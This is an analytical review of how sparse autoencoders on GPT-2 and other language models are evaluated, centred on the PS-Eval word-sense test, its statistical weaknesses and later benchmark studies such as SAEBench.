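WiC is a very small dataset for training SAEs. It has about 7,500 pairs, or 15,000 short texts, which is 300,000 tokens even at a generous 20 tokens per text. Training ran for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192. If the batch size counts tokens, as it usually does for SAEs, training processed 1.6 billion tokens, or more than 5,000 passes through the dataset. For comparison, *PolySAE* (2026), a study of a newer SAE design, trained its GPT-2 small SAEs on 300 million tokens of web text.

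The default dictionary has 24,576 features, more than WiC has texts. An SAE could therefore have a separate feature for each text, which would ruin its recall. The ReLU SAE's high recall (0.90) suggests that this mostly didn't happen. The SAE is also trained without the labels, so it can't learn the answers directly. But Minegishi and colleagues don't report keeping the test sentences out of training, so the features may fit those sentences better than they fit English in general.

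The researchers also trained SAEs on RedPajama, a large collection of general text, at expansion ratios of 32, 64 and 128. These SAEs had higher recall and lower precision than those trained on WiC, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Their top features must therefore also have matched in more of the different-meaning pairs, which means they had lower specificity and separated different meanings less often. The paper does not test the activation functions on SAEs trained on general text, so its main result may not hold for them.

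### Whether an SAE helps at all

Before comparing designs, Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAE features separate meanings better than GPT-2's raw activations do. For each different-meaning pair, they computed the cosine distance between the two raw activations and between the two sets of feature strengths. The distances were small for raw activations and larger for SAE features. The researchers conclude that the SAE "effectively disentangles different meanings".

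This doesn't follow, even apart from the missing same-meaning pairs. Suppose the raw activations for two senses are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine distance is 0.02, because the shared 10 dominates both. An SAE could remove the shared 10 and use one feature for +1 and another for −1. The feature strengths would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine distance of 1. The distance is about 50 times larger, but the SAE has added no information, since a simple rule could already tell the raw activations apart by their second number.

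An SAE with a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 beat a "dense" autoencoder with no penalty (λ = 0) on accuracy, F1, precision and recall, with the largest gain in recall. Some pressure towards sparsity therefore seems to help, which gives some support for using sparsity, one of the usual scores, to judge SAEs.

### Wider dictionaries

Adding features is one of the two standard ways to improve the MSE/L0 trade-off, and it also raised accuracy on PS-Eval:

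| Expansion ratio | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, layer 4 | 0.601 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy, layer 6 | 0.498 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

The smallest SAE at layer 6 performs at chance, and the largest gets two thirds of the pairs right. Choosing an SAE by its MSE and L0 would have worked well on this test. The study's ICLR slide, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, has the heading "Wider SAE is Better".

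The paper adds that accuracy levels off at a ratio of about 64, and infers that there is an optimal size. The evidence for this is a drop of 0.9 percentage points at layer 4. With 1,112 pairs and an accuracy near 0.66, the standard error is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,112) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points, so the drop could easily be chance. At layer 6 accuracy is still rising at 128, though the last step is also too small to mean much. Gains do get smaller as the dictionary grows, but these numbers can't locate a best size.

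The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test pairs. Training the same SAE again from a different random start could also change its score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used test suite for SAEs, and found them noisier than researchers had assumed. The audit did not include PS-Eval, but its finding is a reason to be careful with differences of a point or two.

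### ReLU against JumpReLU and TopK

The main evidence for the paper's claim is that ReLU has the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. As the constant-feature baseline shows, F1 can reward an SAE for having the same top feature everywhere. The paper doesn't list accuracy or specificity for these SAEs, but both follow from precision and recall because the two kinds of pair are equally common:

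specificity = 1 − recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For ReLU at layer 4, precision is 0.659 and recall is 0.903. This gives a specificity of 0.53, and averaging that with recall gives an accuracy of 0.72. The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation:

| SAE at layer 4 | L0 | F1 | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.762 | 0.903 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
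| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.001 | 729 | 0.667 | 0.995 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, initial threshold 0.0001 | 831 | 0.659 | 0.980 | under 0.01 | 0.49 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 190 | 0.617 | 0.754 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 96 | at most 96 | 0.649 | 0.881 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Both JumpReLU SAEs here use the straight-through estimator, and their results are almost exactly those of an SAE whose top feature never changes. For the one with an initial threshold of 0.001, the top features match in about 553 of the 556 same-meaning pairs and about 553 of the 556 different-meaning pairs. Its F1 is 0.667, the baseline value. It still ranks above TopK with k = 384 by F1, although TopK gets 67% of the pairs right and ranks higher by accuracy.

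If each word has its own top JumpReLU feature, the SAE may still separate the word's senses in its weaker features, as in the "bank" example. If a single feature is strongest on every word, something probably went wrong in training. Counting the distinct top features across the dataset would show which is the case.

Lowering TopK's k from 384 to 96 raises recall by 0.26 but lowers specificity by 0.52, so accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.54. The paper also treats the higher recall as a benefit of sparsity, but the derived columns don't support this.

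#### How secure ReLU's lead is

ReLU still has the highest accuracy, but its lead over TopK at layer 4 is uncertain. The width table gives 0.66 for what appears to be the same default ReLU SAE that scores 0.72 here. The paper doesn't explain this difference of about four standard errors. With the lower figure, ReLU and the best TopK SAE are about equally accurate.

ReLU's lead is clearer at layer 6, where its derived accuracy is 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for the three TopK SAEs. ReLU would still be well ahead using the 0.64 from the width table.

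Some of the layer 6 numbers contain errors. The reported F1 for ReLU is 0.751, but its precision and recall give 0.735. On a balanced set, the precision and recall for JumpReLU with an initial threshold of 0.0001 imply a specificity slightly below zero, which is impossible. JumpReLU ranks above ReLU in one appendix caption, which contradicts the text. These errors don't overturn ReLU's lead, but they make small differences harder to trust.

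#### Whether these SAEs had a better trade-off

More basically, the claim is about SAEs with a better MSE/L0 trade-off, and the paper doesn't show that these JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had one. It gives no table of their MSE, and their L0 ranges from 96 to 831, so the comparison holds neither error nor sparsity fixed.

The JumpReLU SAEs are especially odd because JumpReLU is supposed to remove weak activations, but here it left more features active than ReLU did. The two SAEs have L0s of 729 and 831, and the higher value exceeds the 768 numbers in the activation the SAE describes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues adjusted the sparsity penalty to get JumpReLU SAEs at many levels of L0, and the ones they gave to human raters had values near 20, 75 and 150. Their finding of a better frontier is weak evidence about SAEs with L0s as high as these two.

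Minegishi and colleagues chose k = 384 for TopK because, they say, k is typically half the dimension of the activation. This seems to be a misreading of Gao and colleagues, who use that rule for k_aux, the number of inactive features that take part in an extra loss term that keeps features from dying out. For k itself, Gao and colleagues used values such as 32. They also found that at about k = 256, GPT-2 small SAEs began to rely on features that are active very often, and that at k = 512 the features were noticeably less interpretable.

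Few people would use the TopK setting that did best at layer 4. The setting closest to normal practice, k = 96 (*PolySAE* uses 64), scored 0.54. That is much worse than ReLU, which could support the paper's claim, but this TopK SAE also had less than a fifth as many active features as the ReLU SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that L0 by itself affects how much features mix, so the gap may be due to sparsity rather than TopK.

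Gao and colleagues found that TopK did better than ReLU at similar sparsity. Their test used 61 sets of labeled texts, on topics such as sentiment and occupation, and measured how well the best single feature predicted each label. This test can detect a useful feature that PS-Eval would miss because it is never the strongest one on a token. The two results are therefore compatible, but they make it hard to say that ReLU features are better in general.

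Minegishi and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with many values of λ and plotted their MSE against L0, but they don't give PS-Eval scores along that curve. Those scores would have provided a more direct test by showing how word-sense separation changes with sparsity when the design stays the same.

### Deeper layers and attention

Minegishi and colleagues also trained an SAE on each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. MSE and L0 both got worse with depth, while specificity improved from around layer 6. They present this as further evidence that MSE and L0 alone are not enough to evaluate an SAE.

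Minegishi and colleagues warn that specificity is unsafe to read alone, and the ReLU figures suggest that this matters here. From layer 4 to layer 6, specificity rises from 0.53 to 0.61, but recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and accuracy stays at about 0.71. Top features therefore differ more often at layer 6 for same-meaning pairs as well as different-meaning ones. In the width table, layer 6 is less accurate than layer 4 at four of the five ratios.

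The rise in MSE is also hard to interpret. If activations are twice as large in a deeper layer and the SAE makes the same relative error, the squared error is four times as large. The L1 penalty only doubles, so a fixed λ of 0.05 becomes weaker relative to the error, which tends to raise L0. Gao and colleagues avoid the scale problem by dividing MSE by the error of always predicting the average activation. Even with this normalization, error on GPT-2 small grew with depth until the last two layers, so scale probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

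These SAEs reconstruct activations from different layers. A deeper layer can be harder to reconstruct and also contain more information about meaning, because GPT-2 has done more processing by then. That would be a good reason not to choose a layer by MSE, but it would not show that an SAE with a better trade-off could have worse features than another SAE trained on the same layer.

The comparison of components has a similar weakness. Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (a small network that processes each token separately). Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. At layer 4, the SAE trained on attention output had much higher specificity than those trained on MLP output and the residual stream, but lower F1. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps distinguish word meanings.

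Attention must contribute to separating word senses, since context can reach the word only through attention. But random top features would also produce high specificity with low F1. Attention output could differ between two sentences because their other words differ, even when the target word has the same meaning in both.

### SAEs from other groups

Finally, Minegishi and colleagues ran PS-Eval on three publicly available SAEs:

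| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The GPT-2 SAE was not made for PS-Eval, but it does about as well as the best SAE in the width comparison. An accuracy of about 0.66 therefore doesn't depend on training with thousands of passes over WiC.

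The other two are indistinguishable from chance, since the standard error near 0.5 is 1.5 points. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAE settings need tuning for each model, but several other explanations are possible. They chose words that are single tokens in GPT-2 but may not be in the other models. Judging by its file name, the Pythia SAE probably reads attention output rather than the residual stream. Layer 20 is late in Gemma's 26 layers, where the activation may have more to do with predicting the next word, which in this prompt is always "means". The Gemma SAE does use JumpReLU, but with so many other differences, its low score is weak evidence about the effect of JumpReLU.

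### The strongest claim the data support

On GPT-2 small, the study's JumpReLU and TopK SAEs did not separate word senses better than a ReLU SAE, even though both designs had improved the MSE/L0 frontier in other work. Choosing a design for its published frontier therefore doesn't guarantee a better PS-Eval score. The paper gives no clear example of an SAE that beats another on both MSE and L0 but separates word senses worse, so the data don't establish the stronger claim that this can happen.

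## What later studies mean for judging sparse autoencoders

The Tokyo experiments leave open how well SAEs separate word senses, since the best PS-Eval accuracy was only about 0.7. They also leave open whether MSE and L0 predict how useful an SAE will be, for word senses or anything else. Later studies provide more evidence on the second question.

### Features that respond to a word in any sense

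Before turning to SAEs, Ait Hou and Hwa asked whether a language model's neurons follow words or meanings. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people marked the WordNet sense of each word, and picked two clearly different senses of each. They then compared pairs of sentences in four combinations, shown here with "bank":

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
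|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) in both | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for two senses of one word than for a word and its synonym. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the two senses and 0.076 for the synonyms. If neurons mainly followed meaning, the synonyms would have had the higher similarity.

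Some of this is unavoidable, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured the activity at the word's only occurrence, where GPT-2 cannot use clues that come later in the text. But the pattern also appeared in BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, so missing context does not fully explain it.

They then examined public SAEs for GPT-2 small. They called a feature "sense-blind" if it was active for both senses of a word and its average strengths differed by less than half a standard deviation. The share of active features that were sense-blind hardly depended on the size of the dictionary:

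| Layer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 features | 31.7% | 29.1% | 24.1% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| 128,000 features | 32.6% | 31.3% | 25.7% | 22.4% | 25.9% |

For Pythia-410M the range was 19% to 36%.

This can be reconciled with the Tokyo result that wider SAEs do better, because the two studies cover different sizes. These dictionaries have expansion ratios of roughly 43 and 171. In the Tokyo comparison, most of the improvement came below a ratio of 32, and gains beyond it were small. In GPT-2 small, extra features may help up to a total of about 25,000 and help little after that.

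The sense-blind shares also look low compared with the PS-Eval result, in which the public GPT-2 SAE had the same top feature in 62% of different-meaning pairs. One explanation is that word features tend to activate strongly. At layer 5, the smaller SAE had about 21 active features per word, about four of them sense-blind. If one of those four is usually the strongest, PS-Eval usually counts the pair as a failure, regardless of the other 17.

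#### Whether a word feature is a failure

GPT-2 has to represent which word it has just processed, so a feature for the word "bank" can be legitimate if other features distinguish the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that units that respond to a word regardless of its sense probably represent the word before the model has determined its meaning. They describe such features as monosemantic for a word form, though not for a concept. They mainly object to counting these units as evidence of superposition.

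Word features are a bigger problem for someone who wants to change how a model handles one sense. Turning down a "bank" feature affects both the lender and riverside senses. Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether removing neurons from GPT-2 could affect one sense without the other. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. The result for the other sense's neurons was less convincing, because the rise of 0.55 was no larger than the change from removing random neurons.

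Not every sense-blind feature is a word feature, though. One feature in the smaller SAE was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active that often can't identify a particular word, although Ait Hou and Hwa say this one encodes lexical form. The figure of 18% to 36% therefore includes two kinds of defect: word features and features like this one.

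### Why topics can separate when senses do not

Fereidouni and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on SAEs by comparing the whole distribution of a feature's strengths across concepts. For k concepts, a feature's score is

D = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the feature's strengths on text about concept i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the feature behaves the same way on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Averaging D over all features gives the separability score. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

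| | DBpedia topics | News topics | Parts of speech | Named entities | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.405 | 0.366 | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| SAE, 16,000 features, L0 116 | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.431 |
| SAE, 65,000 features, L0 93 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.446 |

These results are compatible with a Gemma 2 2B SAE scoring at chance on PS-Eval. The DBpedia concepts are 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, such as athletes and plants. A feature for the word "goalkeeper" would be active almost entirely in entries on athletes and would get a high score without separating two senses of a word. Even a "bank" feature that ignored meaning could score well if most of the banks in the dataset were companies. The separability score also averages over every feature, while PS-Eval depends on one.

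The scores may be inflated for large SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a D of 1 to any feature whose activity all falls under one concept, so a feature that is active on a single text automatically gets a perfect score. Larger SAEs tend to have more features that are rarely active. Repeating the calculation with shuffled concept labels would show how much of the increase in scores comes from this.

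The study also has evidence that separability can help in practice, but only with a method that makes use of it. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the model's predictions while leaving the others intact. Their method weakened each feature more when its strength was typical of the target concept, and it was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched features off completely, the SAE was better in only 19 of 40.

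A result closer to word senses comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*. Their SAE is of a different kind, because they trained it on the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores, and not on activations. For each context, they measured how much every feature contributed to the score of an ambiguous word, and used eight features per sense to predict which sense was meant. The results for Qwen3.5-2B were:

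| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight features per sense, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% |
| All features | 94.7% |
| The model's full final state | 95.8% |

This shows that small groups of features can separate senses well, which a test of the top feature alone could miss, though the SAEs in PS-Eval may not contain the same information. The last row is also a useful check, because the features retained nearly all the information about senses but added none.

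### Splitting senses at a cost in reconstruction

The Tokyo paper has no clear case of an SAE that separates senses better despite a worse trade-off. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) comes closer. Levinson trained a small second SAE alongside the main one to rebuild the main SAE's feature directions from a short list of shared parts. Training penalized the main SAE for directions that were easy to rebuild, which discouraged features that blend several concepts.

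On GPT-2 large, the penalised SAE had a 9.3% higher reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE with the same number of features, L0 (64) and training data. In the ordinary SAE, one feature covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a feature for each. On Gemma 2 9B, a single feature for baked cookies and browser cookies became one feature for food and two for the web.

These are selected examples, because Levinson searched for features that had split. Levinson gives no count of how often senses separated, or how often the penalty merged features that had been separate. The "me too" feature was also hard to interpret. A language model's description of it scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the description of the original combined feature scored 0.73. On average, though, these scores rose by 7.6%. The comparison is well matched, and a labelled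 word-sense test on both SAEs would make it much stronger.

### How well the usual scores predict other results

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, studied the usual scores on a larger scale. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with between 4,000 and 65,000 features and L0s from 20 to 1,000, and evaluated them on eight metrics. One of the designs, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries, so that a small set of features has to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. This encourages the SAE to keep general features such as "starts with s" intact. On Gemma 2 2B, at L0s of about 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five metrics:

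| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it is active | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a labelled concept | Yes |
| Absorption | How often a general feature is inactive where it should be active | Yes |
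| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact about something and leave related facts alone | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features makes a classifier stop relying on an irrelevant cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features harms only the classifier for that concept | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | No |

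Matryoshka was slightly worse than TopK and its variant BatchTopK on the trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered, which is closely related to the MSE/L0 trade-off. This is better evidence than the Tokyo comparison that relying on the usual scores can lead to choosing the wrong design, because Karvonen and colleagues compared designs over a range of L0s. But Matryoshka's SCR advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and above an L0 of 200 Matryoshka was often no better than the others.

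ReLU had the worst loss recovered here, and every other design beat it on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best scores on single-feature probing. The Tokyo ReLU SAE had an L0 of 531, and PS-Eval also relies on a single feature. ReLU's success on PS-Eval may therefore reflect an advantage of dense ReLU SAEs on single-feature tests rather than better features in general.

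Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. The best L0 also depended on the metric, and 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) likewise found that greater sparsity typically worsens several faults at once.

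### Whether the newer scores are reliable

These comparisons are reliable only if the metrics are. Chanin applied three checks to six SAEBench evaluations, excluding absorption because it tests for one specific fault.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Chanin counts a difference between two single runs as reliable if it exceeds about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs. This threshold was 0.004 for single-feature probing on an expanded set of 113 datasets, but 0.083 for TPP with 50 features removed, where the average score was only 0.094.

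Chanin next tracked scores as SAEs trained. A measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP fell over training when the test removed 500 features. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including the original single-feature probing, the best variant was different for each seed. MSE remains the most precise score, even though it doesn't measure what people want from features.

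The third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. Sparse probing scores tracked recovery fairly well, but TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with it, and a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP, which removes two of Matryoshka's five wins, though the results on absorption and RAVEL are harder to dismiss.

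#### PS-Eval under the same checks

PS-Eval passes the first check easily, because its pairs are fixed and it has no random step. Its result on the second check is unknown, because Minegishi and colleagues reported scores only for finished SAEs, apparently one for each setting.

The third check would require artificial words with known senses, and a small example suggests that PS-Eval could fail it. Suppose a model represents "bank" in a sentence about loans as 5 times a "bank" direction plus 3 times a "finance" direction. In a sentence about fishing, a "river" direction replaces "finance" with the same weight. All three directions are at right angles to each other.

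| SAE | Top feature, loans | Top feature, fishing | L0 | PS-Eval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the three true directions | bank | bank | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fuses the directions in each context | financial bank | river bank | 1 | 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The second has a lower L0 and a perfect PS-Eval score, but it has not found the true directions. Any "finance" feature it has is inactive on "bank", which is absorption again, and this raises its PS-Eval score. Real activations are messier, but the example shows that an SAE can get a high PS-Eval score without having learned a good dictionary.

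### Practical tasks and the standing of SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features as inputs to classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simple methods without SAEs did about as well or better. In a post on the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels noted that newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity but had not significantly improved results on this task. They suggested that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness.

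In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests. A simple linear classifier on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where classifiers using a few SAE features did distinctly worse. The team cited this result and similar failures elsewhere. Poor proxy metrics were part of the background but not the main reason. The team still considered SAEs useful for exploring data and models, but advised researchers to focus "much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs".

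In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's wider move towards methods it could test on tasks tied to safety goals. Work on SAEs has continued, but the case for using them is narrower. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be weak for acting on known concepts but are powerful for finding unknown ones. If so, PS-Eval tests the less promising use, because lexicographers have already listed the word senses it covers.

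### Comparing SAEs in practice

A fair comparison of two designs needs several SAEs of each, trained at different sparsities. Karvonen and colleagues recommend L0 values from 20 to 200, with closely matched baselines. For PS-Eval, that would mean plotting accuracy against L0 for each design while holding the width, layer and training text fixed.

Trivial baselines should appear beside every score. For word senses, these include an SAE whose top feature never changes, shuffled labels and the same classifier on raw activations. An SAE with random features should also be included, because a score it can match is poor evidence that training found anything. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

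The choice of metrics should depend on the intended use. Someone who wants to suppress one sense of a word needs to test suppression, including its effect on the other senses, while readable features matter more to someone looking for unknown patterns. MSE and L0 should still be used alongside these tests to check lost information and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining all the metrics into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

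A word-sense test should also use more than the top feature. Researchers could use some sentences to choose a small group of features for each sense, then test the group on other sentences, as He and colleagues did. Reporting results for the top feature as well would show whether one feature is enough to identify a sense or the information is spread over several.

Finally, researchers should train each SAE from several seeds and publish results for individual pairs. Suppose two SAEs disagree on 200 of PS-Eval's 1,112 pairs, with the first right on 115 of these and the second on 85. Their accuracies differ by 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But both SAEs were tested on the same pairs, so only the disagreements affect the difference. The standard error is then √200 / 1,112, or about 1.3 points,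 which makes chance a less likely explanation. This figure doesn't measure variation between training runs, so researchers also need several seeds to test whether the lead would survive retraining.
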